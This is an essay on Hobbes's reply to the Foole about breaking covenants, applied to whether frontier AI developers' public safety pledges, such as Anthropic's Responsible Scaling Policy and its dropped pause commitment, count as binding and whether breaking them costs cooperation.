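# Hobbes's reply to the Foole and AI developers who break safety promises

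## The Foole, covenants and AI safety pledges

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) was an English philosopher who lived through the English Civil War and concluded that almost any government is better than none. In chapter 15 of his main work, *Leviathan* (1651), he argues with an imagined objector, the Foole, who holds that breaking an agreement is reasonable whenever it benefits the breaker. Hobbes replies that the Foole misjudges the benefit, because someone known to break agreements cannot rely on anyone's help afterwards. Philosophers still debate this reply because Hobbes is trying to show that even a thoroughly selfish person has reason to keep his word.

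Since 2023 the companies that build the most powerful AI systems have publicly promised to take precautions, and some have since weakened or withdrawn those promises. These companies depend heavily on other people's money, labour and custom, so what happened to those that went back on their promises is an imperfect test of Hobbes's reply.

### Agreements without a government

Hobbes begins with people living under no common power able to enforce their agreements. He calls this the condition of mere nature, and most later writers call it the state of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* describes it as a state of "perfectly private judgment", in which each person decides for himself what he needs and what others owe him, and nobody has the authority to settle the disputes that follow.

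In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that people without a government would be at war. They are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or joining with others. They want the same things, each has reason to strike first at anyone who might attack him, and a few enjoy conquest for its own sake. Hobbes considers people to be at war for as long as they know that others are ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, even when nobody is fighting. He compares this to bad weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a single shower. Nobody would plant or build much, because someone else might take it, and life would be "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Hobbes did not believe that the whole world had ever lived like this, but he thought that civil war came close. He asked doubters why they lock their chests at home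 even with laws and officers to protect them.

The way out depends on what Hobbes calls laws of nature. In chapter 14, he defines a law of nature as a rule, discovered by reason, that forbids a person to do what would destroy his life or take away the means of preserving it. Scholars disagree about whether such rules are ultimately advice, divine commands or moral duties of some other sort, but Hobbes bases his reply to the Foole on self-preservation, the only ground the Foole accepts.

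Hobbes's first law of nature is to seek peace wherever there is hope of getting it. The second is to give up one's right to everything, provided others do the same. He adds this condition because a man who laid down his right while others kept theirs would only "expose himself to prey". The third law is "that men perform their covenants made". Without it the first two would achieve nothing, since people could agree to live in peace and then ignore the agreement.

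A covenant is an agreement in which at least one party performs later and the other has to trust him in the meantime. When two people exchange bread for coins, both perform at once, so neither has to trust the other. Hobbes thought words alone were weak security for a covenant. In his view, people keep their promises either from fear of the consequences of breaking them or from pride in being the sort of person who keeps them. He considered such pride too rare to count on, "especially in the pursuers of wealth, command, or sensual pleasure".

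For Hobbes, some agreements in the state of nature do not bind. If neither side has yet performed and no power stands over them both, any reasonable suspicion makes the covenant void, because whoever went first would be putting himself in an enemy's power. Hobbes's general remedy is a sovereign strong enough to punish those who break their word. But he recognises a harder case, where one party has already done his part. The Foole's question is about the party who has yet to perform, and also about people who live under a power that can compel them.

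### The Foole's question

Hobbes's Foole gets his name from the Psalms, where the fool says in his heart that there is no God. The modernised text in Standard Ebooks' *Of Other Laws of Nature* has "fool", but writers on Hobbes usually keep the old spelling. The Foole says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. He grants that covenants exist, that people sometimes break them, and that breaking them is usually called injustice. But he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable for a man whose reason tells him to pursue his own good, especially when the gain, such as a kingdom he could seize, is large enough to protect him from other people's anger.

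Two neighbouring farmers each need the other's help to harvest their corn. The first farmer's corn is ripe today and the second's will be ripe tomorrow. The second farmer works all day in the first's field because the first has promised to help him in return. By evening the first farmer's corn is in the barn. Helping his neighbour tomorrow would tire him and bring him nothing he does not already have, so the Foole sees no reason for him to keep his promise.

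The example of the two harvests comes from *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of the philosopher David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. In Hume's version, the farmers make no promises, neither trusts the other enough to help first, and both lose their crops. Hume thought people invented promises to solve this problem. A person who says "I promise" accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails to perform, which gives him a new motive to do what he promised.

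Hobbes replies to the Foole that no one can defend himself alone, so everyone needs confederates. A man who breaks his covenant in effect declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him. They would take him in or keep him only by mistake, and he cannot sensibly rely on other people's mistakes to keep him alive.

Both answers depend on other people learning that a promise was broken. Course notes from Pomona College, *Hume on Promises* (2023), point out that in a large society most people will never hear that a given person broke a promise, so self-interest becomes an unreliable motive for keeping promises. Hume relied on education and moral feeling to compensate.

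### Promises about AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A safety pledge is a public statement by such a company that it will take, or refrain from, some action to limit harm from its AI. Pledges differ greatly in how much they require. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains a promise to have independent experts test models before major releases, which outsiders can more or less check. It also contains a promise to build AI that helps address "society's greatest challenges", and it is hard to say what would count as breaking that promise.

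A safety framework is a more elaborate, published policy that links what a developer's models can do to the safeguards the developer must have in place. Anthropic (2023) published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. The company placed its models at the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if, for example, access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow. Anthropic promised that before training such a model, it would have security good enough that criminals, though perhaps not states, would be unlikely to steal the model. It also promised to have experts try hard to make the model do harm before release, and to withhold the model if they found a risk of catastrophe.

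The policy also committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. This kind of promise, called a pause commitment, is the one a developer would lose most by keeping. Other companies have made such commitments too. METR, a non-profit that studies the dangers of frontier models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and for halting development in eight.

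The pledges came in waves:

- In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the seven companies named in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), made eight commitments to the US government, intending them to last until regulation covered the same ground.
- From September 2023, starting with Anthropic, developers published safety frameworks of their own.
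- In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks and, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.

### How far the comparison holds

The developers made these promises while competing with one another, and at the time almost nobody could make them keep their word. The White House called the 2023 commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies at Seoul described theirs as voluntary, and *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the full text held in the policy archive AGORA, lets them change their approach so long as they publicly explain why. This is fairly close to Hobbes's problem of covenants with no power to enforce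 them.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company's main reason was that a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind, leaving less careful rivals in the lead and losing its own ability to do safety research. This reasoning is much closer to Hobbes's second law, under which nobody need disarm while others stay armed, than to the argument of the Foole, who keeps the benefit of someone else's performance and withholds his own. Anthropic also left its existing safeguards in place. Williams and Freund largely accept the company's reasoning, but they report complaints that it had let people believe the commitment was more binding than it was, and they think it failed to correct that impression. It is also hard to say whether a pledge like this is a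 covenant at all.

Hobbes's argument fits the developers better than the farmers in one respect. A farmer might deny that he ever promised anything, or move to a village where nobody has heard of him, but frontier developers publish their promises and other people keep the old copies. METR's index, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, so anyone can compare them. Outsiders have a much harder time seeing what a company does inside its own laboratory, and a pledge that it quietly ignores may go unnoticed for longer than one that it rewrites.

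The comparison also fails in two ways. First, companies operate under states. Courts enforce their contracts and police protect their buildings, whatever others think of their safety policies. The law has also begun to cover the pledges themselves. California's SB 53, which the governor signed on September 29, 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation, according to another law firm, ZwillGen. That is not much money for companies of this size, and each developer writes the framework that the state holds it to. Still, the law complicates the test, because a developer that keeps a promise under SB 53 may fear the attorney general rather than the loss of its allies, and only the second fear would support Hobbes's reply to the Foole.

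The other failure is that an organisation can survive a great deal of distrust that would kill a man on his own. Hobbes's outcast "perisheth", but a developer that loses an investor may find another, borrow on worse terms or grow more slowly. If it goes bankrupt, its staff will mostly find other jobs. Hobbes noticed something similar about kings. In chapter 13 he wrote that they have no power above them and stand towards one another like gladiators, with weapons pointing, but their subjects go on working behind the frontier forts, so the misery of the individual state of nature does not follow.

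This weakens the analogy without, I think it is fair to say, destroying it.

Hobbes's reply applies to an AI developer as long as the developer would lose more from exclusion than it gained by dropping the pledge, even if it would survive being excluded. A developer has plenty to lose, because it needs vast amounts of capital and computing power, scarce researchers and the tolerance of governments.

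Did the developers that dropped safety pledges lose the cooperation they needed? If not, Hobbes's reply went wrong in their case, and there are several possible reasons. The developers may not have needed the people they let down. Those people may never have found out, or they may have found out and kept cooperating. Or they may have left, but this was a loss the developers could easily bear.

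## What Hobbes's reply says and how scholars read it

Hobbes's exchange with the Foole takes up only a few paragraphs of chapter 15. Scholars disagree about it largely because Hobbes says so little about people who break a covenant and get away with it.

### The Foole's case

Hobbes and the Foole both assume that everyone has to look after his own survival and contentment. In the doctoral dissertation *Thomas Hobbes' Response to the Fool*, Corsa (2011) breaks the Foole's argument into steps. A person can sometimes reasonably believe that breaking a covenant would benefit him, and when he can, it is reasonable for him to break it. So breaking covenants is sometimes reasonable. Corsa points out that Hobbes does not seem to dispute the link between reason and benefit, and even writes "against reason, that is, against the benefit" as though the two phrases meant the same. Hobbes therefore has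 to show that nobody can ever reasonably expect to gain from breaking a valid covenant.

The Foole makes the case as hard for Hobbes as possible by asking about a benefit so large that the man who gets it can ignore "not only the dispraise, and revilings, but also the power of other men". Most of his examples are about thrones. Jupiter overthrew his father Saturn, and the people who believed this still worshipped Jupiter as the avenger of injustice. The jurist Edward Coke wrote that if the rightful heir to the English crown had been condemned for treason, the crown would still pass to him and the condemnation would immediately lapse. An heir who murdered his father, the king, would therefore become king himself, and the courts would try murderers in his name. The Foole concludes that such an act may be called unjust but cannot be against reason.

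A man who cheats his neighbour over a harvest still has to live among neighbours, but the heir's crime could free him from needing anybody's goodwill.

### The reply

Hobbes calls this reasoning "specious" and false. He considers only covenants where the other party has already performed or some power will make him perform. Kiesselbach (2010), in *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation*, observes that nearly all the rest of Hobbes's reply concerns cases where one party has already performed and there is no government, as with the farmer whose corn is already in the barn.

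Hobbes then says that a man who does something he should expect to destroy him acts unreasonably, even if an accident he could not have expected turns it to his advantage. Corsa quotes another Hobbes scholar, S. A. Lloyd, who compares this to someone winning the lottery with his family's birthdays. The win does not make this a good way to choose numbers, or show that he should have bought a ticket. The lecture notes for the University of Michigan's *Philosophy 433* suggest that Hobbes is telling people to maximise the good they can expect, given the probabilities, rather than the good they happen to get.

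This makes Hobbes harder to refute with examples from history. A few traitors who died rich and peacefully are not enough. There would have to be so many that a reasonable person would start to expect the same result.

Hobbes then makes his main argument, that a man who breaks his covenant cannot count on the confederates he needs to stay alive. In the modernised Standard Ebooks text, such a man "consequently declareth that he thinks he may with reason do so". If his confederates leave him or throw him out, he dies. If he survives among them, it is only because of other men's errors, which he could not have foreseen.

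The argument rests on four premises:

- Dependence: the breaker needs other people's help.
- Disclosure: those people learn that he broke his covenant.
- Exclusion: having learned it, they refuse to take him in or keep him.
- Loss: being without them costs him more than he gained by the breach.

A little algebra, which Hobbes does not use, shows how his premises work together. Suppose a breach would gain a man G. Let p be the chance that his partners find out, q the chance that they then exclude him, and L what he would lose by being excluded. If he simply compares expected gains and losses, he does better by breaching whenever G is greater than p × q × L. Hobbes sets L at the man's life, which makes it enormous, and writes as though p were close to 1. L is large because the man depends on his partners. If he needed nobody, he would lose nothing when they left. Game theorists have built much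 fuller models of the same idea, in which people deal with one another repeatedly.

Hobbes's premise about exclusion is that keeping a known promise-breaker is a mistake, not that people always throw him out. He says that anyone who spares the breaker does so "only out of ignorance of what is good for themselves". But a partner might know all about the breach and stay anyway. He may think that the breaker could not do the same to him, or that he could recover his losses, and that the breaker is worth keeping in the meantime. If he is right, he has made no error, and the breaker who counts on him is counting on his good sense. Hobbes does not discuss this partner. Leaving him out is natural in an alliance for defence, where an ally who deserts at the wrong moment gets you killed, but much less natural when the breaker is a supplier who is paid in advance.

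The threat of exclusion also depends on whom the breaker has cheated. Hobbes holds that a captive in the state of nature who promises his captor a ransom has to pay it. Corsa imagines a captor from a remote country, with no friends who could make trouble afterwards. Many people would not pay, and it is hard to believe that their neighbours would treat them badly for it. Corsa agrees with Hobbes that no one should be a Foole, but concedes that the threat seems too weak in this case. Corsa relies instead on the argument that only a thoroughly just person can reach the greatest happiness.

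Hobbes also limits what other people may do to someone who breaks covenants. He rejects the view, held by some of his contemporaries, that nobody had to keep faith with heretics or with people who habitually broke faith with others. If a man's fault is bad enough to release you from your covenant with him, Hobbes says, it should have been bad enough to stop you making it. Someone who makes a covenant with a notorious cheat therefore can't use the old cheating to justify breaking it. People who want to exclude a man for what he is already known to have done should do so before making the next agreement with him, although Hobbes elsewhere tells people to pardon offenders who repent.

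### Seizing a kingdom

Hobbes answers the Foole's grandest examples separately. He dismisses winning heaven by injustice as "frivolous", because the only imaginable way to get there is to keep covenants. He takes rebellion more seriously and gives two reasons against it. A rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, even if he eventually does, and by succeeding he teaches others to take the throne from him in the same way.

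Hobbes's claim about the rebel's chances does not really answer the Foole's question. The Foole asked about a man nobody could hurt, and Hobbes replies that no one could reasonably expect to become that man. This reply depends on the odds, and Hobbes did not think that the wicked usually fail. Corsa cites a passage elsewhere in *Leviathan* where Hobbes says that men have seen "in all places and all ages" how force and victory authorise unjust actions. In another passage, Hobbes says the question of why evil men often prosper has shaken the faith of philosophers as well as ordinary people.

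The argument from example is better, because it applies to rebels who win. A general who makes himself king shows every other general how to do it. He may be able to ignore what people say about him, but they can still plot to kill him in his sleep. The argument would fail only against a usurper who could stop anyone from copying him, and no king in Hobbes's time could be sure of that. An AI developer might persuade itself that a large enough technical lead would stop others from copying it, and it would then be reasoning much like the heir in the Foole's example.

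Springborg (2010) argues in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King* that the usurper is central to the passage. In the Latin version of *Leviathan*, Hobbes calls the Foole *insipiens*, the word used in the Latin Psalm. Springborg takes it to mean a madman whose rebellion ruins both himself and his people. Medieval artists in France and England often illustrated the Psalm verse with a tyrant king. Springborg admits that Hobbes may never have seen these pictures, so they are weak evidence of what he meant.

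Springborg notes that Hobbes supported the Stuarts, then Cromwell, then the Stuarts again, and that his contemporaries called him "the windcock". He therefore had good reason to explain which changes of allegiance were foolish and which were not.

### Open and secret breaches

The reply has not convinced many people. Kiesselbach quotes A. Zaitchik, who found its problems "so astoundingly obvious that one must wonder how Hobbes dared to give it". The main problem is that the Foole can accept everything Hobbes says about what happens to known covenant-breakers and still resolve to break his covenants only when nobody will find out. Kiesselbach thinks Hobbes has no answer to this.

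Hoekstra (1997), in *Hobbes and the Foole*, defends Hobbes by narrowing the claim he has to prove. Springborg explains that Hoekstra distinguishes three Fooles. The Silent Foole merely thinks that there is no such thing as justice, the Explicit Foole says so, and the Flagrant Foole acts so blatantly that he might as well have said so. Hoekstra thinks Hobbes is warning people against revealing this belief by word or deed. Groups do sometimes admit covenant-breakers by mistake, and the Foole hopes to profit from this, but a man who has advertised his opinions would be unwise to rely on it. This reading explains why Hobbes twice writes of *declaring*, a word he would not have needed if he meant only that the man had broken his covenant.

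The opening of the passage fits Hoekstra's reading less well. Springborg points out that the Foole speaks "in his heart" first and only "sometimes also with his tongue". Another objection is that Hoekstra saves the reply by making it trivial, since hardly anyone needs to be told not to announce that he cheats. Peter Hayes, answering Hoekstra in an article, wrote that "the only fool worth arguing against is the silent one". Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, agrees and prefers the terms overt and covert Fools. Robson argues that an announcement can only make breaking covenants less prudent, so a good argument against the covert Fool would also work against the overt one.

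Hobbes may have noticed the difficulty. In the Latin *Leviathan* of 1668, he cut the words about the breaker declaring that he may with reason do so. Kiesselbach thinks Hobbes cut them because he knew they drew attention to the weakest point in his argument and had nothing better to put there. Hoekstra also noticed the cut, but regards it as a small adjustment to a thesis that was already modest. The omission alone does not easily settle the question. Still, Kiesselbach has a point that Hobbes had seventeen years to say what happens to a breaker who is safe from discovery, and never did.

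Robson tries to supply what is missing by arguing that the covert Fool will feel guilty about his early breaches. If the guilt continues, it makes his life worse, and if he gets used to it, he will break more and more covenants until someone catches him. He may also come to believe that everyone else is as untrustworthy as he is, which Robson thinks would be intolerable. These psychological claims will be truer of some people than of others. Robson accepts that they do not apply to a man with three months to live who can cheat once without being discovered. A company cannot feel guilt, although its employees can, but it can get into the habit of breaking its word.

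None of this helps someone who breaks his word in public. His breach is certain to be disclosed, so p is 1. Hoekstra and Robson disagree about whom Hobbes was answering, but both give us reason to expect that an open promise-breaker will do worse than a secret one.

A promise-breaker may also give reasons. Hobbes's breaker declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him. Someone who says "I stopped because the danger had passed" or "I stopped because nobody else was doing it" has not explicitly declared that, and his partners have to decide whether to believe him.

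In an interpretation that Corsa adopts and extends, David Boonin-Vail argues that Hobbes's confederates exclude a man for the disposition that his breach reveals, rather than for the breach itself. Boonin-Vail relies on a comparison that Hobbes makes a little later in the chapter between people and building stones. A builder throws away a stone that takes up too much room and is too hard to trim. If people are like this, one broken covenant need not get a man excluded, so long as his partners think they can trust him in future. This would explain why people who break covenants give reasons, since they are trying to persuade their partners that the breach was due to their circumstances and not their disposition.

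Hobbes writes that a just man keeps that name despite a few unjust actions, if these come from "sudden passion" or from a mistake about things or persons. A developer who plans a breach for months and then explains it in a long document is not acting from sudden passion. The developer can still plead a mistake about the facts, or argue that the covenant was no longer binding, but would sound exactly like the Foole if they said they broke it because keeping it had become too much of a disadvantage.

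### Rules, dispositions and self-binding

Gregory Kavka, a philosopher who wrote a book on Hobbes's political theory, put the standard objection most clearly. He distinguished offensive violations, in which someone breaks faith with a person who is keeping it, from defensive violations, in which someone refuses to perform towards a person who has broken faith or is expected to. Hobbes does not object to defensive violations. But in a passage that Robson quotes, Kavka says that even an offensive violation will be rational if the chance of discovery and punishment is small enough and the gain large enough. If a man would lose a hundred times as much from exclusion as he gains from the breach, by this reasoning he should still break faith whenever the chance that his partners will discover and exclude him is below one in a hundred.

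Kavka thought that Hobbes could answer this. As Kiesselbach summarises his view, people in Hobbes's theory choose between rules of conduct, not single acts, and when disaster is possible they put avoiding it ahead of calculating their interests. Someone who decides case by case has to estimate his chances of getting caught every time. He usually wants to conclude that he won't be, and one mistake may lose him everything. Someone who simply keeps his covenants avoids both the estimating and the risk. Kavka admitted that there might be "platinum opportunities", in which the gain is vast and discovery almost impossible, and that a rule with an exception for them might seem better in theory. He doubted that the exception was worth having, because such opportunities are rare and people easily mistake other situations for them.

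*Leviathan* offers some support for this. Hobbes calls justice "a rule of reason" and defines laws of nature as general rules. But his reply begins with a man who "doth a thing", and his answer about rebellion concerns a single attempt. The appeal to disaster also has less force for an organisation that could survive losing several partners. If exclusion would be damaging but not ruinous, the organisation has no special reason to stop calculating case by case.

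Someone who openly breaks a promise will often call it a defensive violation, claiming that others were not keeping their side or never would. If that is true, and the rule he had been following allowed for it, Kavka's argument does not count against him and his partners have no reason to leave. They should check whether he stated the exception when he made the promise. If he came up with it only when he needed it, he is deciding case by case rather than following a rule.

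The philosopher David Gauthier thought that Hobbes's argument needed a more drastic change. In a passage from *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that Zenzinger quotes in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, Gauthier says Hobbes should have argued that it is rational to keep a covenant even when keeping it does not benefit you, provided that you benefit from being the sort of person who keeps covenants. "But this he never says," Gauthier writes. As long as Hobbes holds that keeping a particular covenant is rational only if doing so benefits you, he and the Foole differ only in how far ahead they look.

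Gauthier therefore distinguishes two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits him most each time. A constrained maximiser keeps his agreements with others who are disposed to keep theirs, even when he could gain by cheating them, and refuses to cooperate with straightforward maximisers. Which kind does better depends on whether people can tell them apart. Suppose cheating someone who cooperates is worth 3, cooperating with each other is worth 2, not cooperating is worth 1, and being cheated is worth 0. The table gives your payoffs, first if constrained maximisers cooperate with everyone because they can't tell people apart, and then if everyone can see which kind everyone else is.

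| You | Your partner | Dispositions hidden | Dispositions visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | Constrained | 2 | 2 |
| Constrained | Straightforward | 0 | 1 |
| Straightforward | Constrained | 3 | 1 |
| Straightforward | Straightforward | 1 | 1 |

The straightforward maximiser does better whoever he meets if dispositions are hidden. When they are visible, nobody cooperates with him, so he never gets the payoff of 3. The constrained maximiser then does at least as well against everyone and better against other constrained maximisers. Gauthier knew that real people's dispositions are not fully visible, but argued that partial visibility could be enough to make constrained maximisation the better strategy.

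Zenzinger also objects that if people can change their dispositions, someone can sincerely be a constrained maximizer while you decide whether to perform, then become a straightforward maximizer once you have. You would foresee this and not perform, so cooperation would collapse. Gauthier therefore also needs people to give up the ability to change, and Zenzinger says Gauthier never explicitly argues for this.

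This is a weak account of what Hobbes meant, and Gauthier himself admits that Hobbes did not say it. The closest passage in chapter 15 describes the just man, who scorns to owe his contentment to "fraud or breach of promise". Hobbes says that this quality is "rarely found", and Kiesselbach reads the passage as a slip in which Hobbes relies on an idea of justice that his theory does not justify.

On Gauthier's theory, an open breaker who drops a commitment because keeping it has become a burden shows that his disposition was never fixed, and constrained maximisers should stop dealing with him. If he drops it because the people he was cooperating with turned out to be straightforward maximisers, he is doing what a constrained maximiser would do, and his partners should be reassured. Both kinds of breaker would probably publish the same explanation, so their partners will have to look at what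 the other parties actually did.

Lovett, in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, offers a less demanding version. He thinks Hobbes meant, but had not fully worked out, that it is sometimes prudent to prevent yourself from being fully prudent later. The farmer who wants help today has an interest in making it impossible, or at least very awkward, for himself to refuse help tomorrow. He might leave his horse in his neighbour's stable until both harvests are in. This reading fits Hobbes's low opinion of mere words and his belief that people need a sovereign to hold them to their agreements, but it does not explain why the reply is almost entirely about what happens after a breach. If Lovett is right, an open breach mainly shows that the breaker had not bound himself well enough. His partners need not shun him, but they should ask for security, such as the horse, next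 time.

Alternatively, Hobbes may have been using two ideas of reason at once. Molander (2023) argues in *Reason and Justice* that the reply is vague because Hobbes never resolved a tension between what the philosopher John Rawls called the rational and the reasonable, and that this has led commentators to contradict one another. For Rawls, a rational person pursues his own ends effectively, while a reasonable one is willing to live by fair terms that others could also accept. The reply is nearly always about the rational. But later in the same chapter Hobbes forbids people entering into peace to reserve for themselves any right they would not be content for everyone else to have, which sounds much more like the reasonable.

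Molander's distinction between the rational and the reasonable helps when someone defends a breach in public. "We would have lost too much" is a rational reason, and a selfish partner may understand it perfectly and conclude that he could be the next one betrayed. "Anyone in our position should be free to do this" appeals to the reasonable. It commits the speaker to accepting the same conduct from his rivals, and people can later check whether he does.

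Some scholars think the obligation never rested on prudence. Kiesselbach cites Aloysius Martinich, who holds that Hobbes's laws of nature bind people morally because God commands them, whether or not obeying them helps anyone survive. If Martinich is right, people are obliged to keep their promises even if those who break them prosper. Whether promise-breakers prosper would still matter to Hobbes's reply to the Foole, since Hobbes cannot appeal to a fear of God that the Foole lacks.

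### Why anyone would need a sovereign

If exclusion is a good reason to keep covenants, it is unclear why Hobbes thinks people need a government. Pomona College's *Hobbes's Laws of Nature* (2010), a course handout, quotes a version of this worry from the philosopher Jean Hampton. Alice agrees to give Bill her horse in return for his cow, and Alice has to go first. If she accepts Hobbes's reply to the Foole, she knows that it will be rational for Bill to hand over the cow once she has handed over the horse, so she can safely go first if Bill is rational. But Hobbes says that promises like these are void in the state of nature because it is not safe to go first. And if Alice and Bill can trade like this, so can everyone else, which makes the state of nature look fairly peaceful.

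Gauthier would be happy with that result. Hobbes's subjects give up nearly all their rights to the sovereign, so people who could keep their agreements without one would be better off. Zenzinger answers on Hobbes's behalf that this is a reason to do without a sovereign only if people can manage without one.

Hobbes had grounds for thinking that the reasons in his reply can't make promises dependable without a sovereign. Someone relying on a promise needs to know what the other party will do, and the reply shows only what that party has good reason to do. Hobbes thought most people were "too busy in getting food, and the rest too negligent to understand" his reasoning about the laws of nature. A sovereign's punishments work even on people who have never thought about the matter. Excluding promise-breakers also depends on many people hearing about a breach and each deciding to act on it, whereas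 a sovereign can punish the breaker without waiting for them.

Hobbes discusses a further problem at the end of his list of natural laws. Even people who mean to obey these laws will disagree about whether someone did a certain thing and, if he did, whether it was against the law. Hobbes says that nobody is a fit judge in his own case, and that unless the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, "they are as far from peace as ever".

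This causes particular trouble when someone breaks an agreement openly and gives his reasons. His partners all know what he did, but they may not agree that it was a breach. With no arbitrator, each has to decide alone, and those who would lose most by leaving him are likely to find his reasons the most convincing.

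## Which safety pledges are covenants in Hobbes's sense

Hobbes thought that many promises bind nobody, and he left them out of his reply to the Foole. Several of the best-known safety pledges look a lot like those promises, so partners who argue over whether a developer broke a covenant may find that the developer never made one.

### The limit on the reply

Hobbes's reply covers only cases where one party has already performed or some power can make the parties perform, because he says other mutual promises "are no covenants".

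Suppose the two farmers promise in March to help each other in August, in a place with no courts. If one of them learns in July that the other means to cheat, he can stay at home, because he might lose his crop by going first. But once his neighbour has spent a day working in his field, he risks nothing by returning the help, so he can no longer say that he is protecting himself. Where there are courts, the man who goes first cannot use that excuse either, because a judge will make the other do his share.

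Hobbes also restricts which fears can void a covenant. In chapter 14 (Standard Ebooks text), he says the fear must come from "some new fact, or other sign of the will not to perform". Something a man already knew when he promised therefore cannot excuse him from keeping the promise.

Hobbes is not entirely consistent about when covenants are valid. Just before the Foole appears, he writes that they become valid only once there is a civil power to enforce them. Taken literally, this would mean that his reply doesn't apply to any covenant in the state of nature. But he also says that a captive owes his ransom even there, because he has already received his life. The reply makes sense only if Hobbes is right about the ransom, so the ransom passage is the better guide to what he meant.

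### Gifts and words about the future

In a covenant both sides transfer some right. When only one side does, Hobbes calls the transfer a free gift. It remains a gift even if the giver hopes to gain something, such as friendship or "the reputation of charity, or magnanimity". A company that publishes a safety policy to improve its reputation is therefore making a gift at most.

For Hobbes, whether a promised gift binds the giver depends partly on the tense of the promise. Saying "I will give you this tomorrow" transfers nothing, because the words show that the speaker has not given it yet, whereas saying "I give you this, to be delivered tomorrow" transfers it immediately. Most safety pledges are in the future tense, like the first example.

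Words in the future tense do bind a speaker who has already received the benefit he is promising to repay. The other person would not have gone first without taking the words as a commitment, and the speaker was content to let him take them that way. Such words can also bind a giver who gets nothing in return, if something besides his words shows that he means it. In Hobbes's example, a man who offers a prize for winning a race owes it to the winner, because if he did not want people to take him at his word, "he should not have let them run".

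A covenant also needs someone to accept it. Hobbes says nobody can make a covenant with an animal, because it cannot understand or accept the offer. He also says nobody can make one with God except through someone who speaks for him. By the same reasoning, a company cannot make a covenant with humanity or future generations unless somebody acts on their behalf.

A person can end a covenant by performing it or by obtaining forgiveness from whoever holds the promise. Forgiveness returns the right to the promiser. In chapter 26, writing about sovereigns, Hobbes concludes that a man bound only to himself is not bound, since he can release himself whenever he likes.

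### The master, the servant and the money

Chapter 15 distinguishes damage from injury, and the distinction matters for safety pledges. In Hobbes's example, a master orders his servant to give money to a stranger, and the servant does not do it. The stranger suffers the damage because he goes without the money. But only the master suffers an injury, which for Hobbes means the wrong of a broken covenant, because the servant had promised to obey him and had promised the stranger nothing. The master could also cancel the order, and the stranger would have no right to object.

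Safety pledges mostly protect people who have never dealt with the company making the pledge. If a company promises to prevent its AI model from helping someone start an epidemic, the people who would die in that epidemic are third-party beneficiaries of the promise. If the company broke its promise, most of them could die without suffering what Hobbes calls an injury, because the company made no covenant with them.

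Hobbes adds that private men may forgive each other's debts but not robberies or other violence, because robbery and violence injure the commonwealth as well as the victim. So a state can protect a stranger by law even when no covenant does.

### Sorting the pledges

The table sorts safety pledges by Hobbes's tests. In every row the public suffers most of the damage if the pledge fails.

| Pledge | Who performed first | Who can release the developer | Who suffers the injury |
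|---|---|---|---|
| A framework its author may amend | Usually nobody | The developer | Nobody, unless the developer let people rely on it |
| A commitment to a government | Disputed | Each government, for itself | The government, if there was a covenant |
| A promise to staff or donors | The staff or donors | Each of them, for himself | Whoever gave work or money and has not released the developer |
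| A duty fixed in law | Nobody needs to, because the state can compel | The legislature | The state |
| A duty fixed in a corporate charter | The shareholders, by investing | The shareholders, by changing the charter | The shareholders |

**Frameworks.** Anthropic asked for nothing in return when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it kept the power to rewrite it. As Williams and Freund explain, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The Foole could drop a promise like this without breaking a covenant, provided he rewrote it first.

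Hobbes lets a man give up a right by "simply renouncing it", without caring who benefits. A developer that gave up the right to train dangerous models would then be under an obligation even if it received nothing in return. Someone might argue on this basis that the policy was binding, but a developer that reserves the power to change its mind has not given up much.

Hobbes's example of a race gives a better argument that the pause commitment was binding. He says that someone who offers a prize to the winner is bound by the offer, because if he did not want his words understood that way, he should not have let the runners run. Many people thought the pause commitment was binding and Anthropic did not correct them, so it arguably did the same. The strength of the argument depends on whether they acted on that belief. An engineer who turned down a better offer because of the commitment has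 a real complaint, but someone who only read the policy and approved of it does not. Anthropic could answer that anyone could read the escape clause, although it was in a footnote.

If the pause commitment was a covenant with such people, Anthropic's reason for dropping it has a problem, because Hobbes does not accept a fear that the promiser already had when he promised. Anthropic feared falling behind less careful rivals, but it already had rivals when it made the commitment in September 2023, and no other developer had published a framework then. In Anthropic's defence, it had since seen how the next two years went. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the 2026 version, thought that sufficient regulation was not "looking likely". The escape clause had also named competition as an exception well before Anthropic relied on it.

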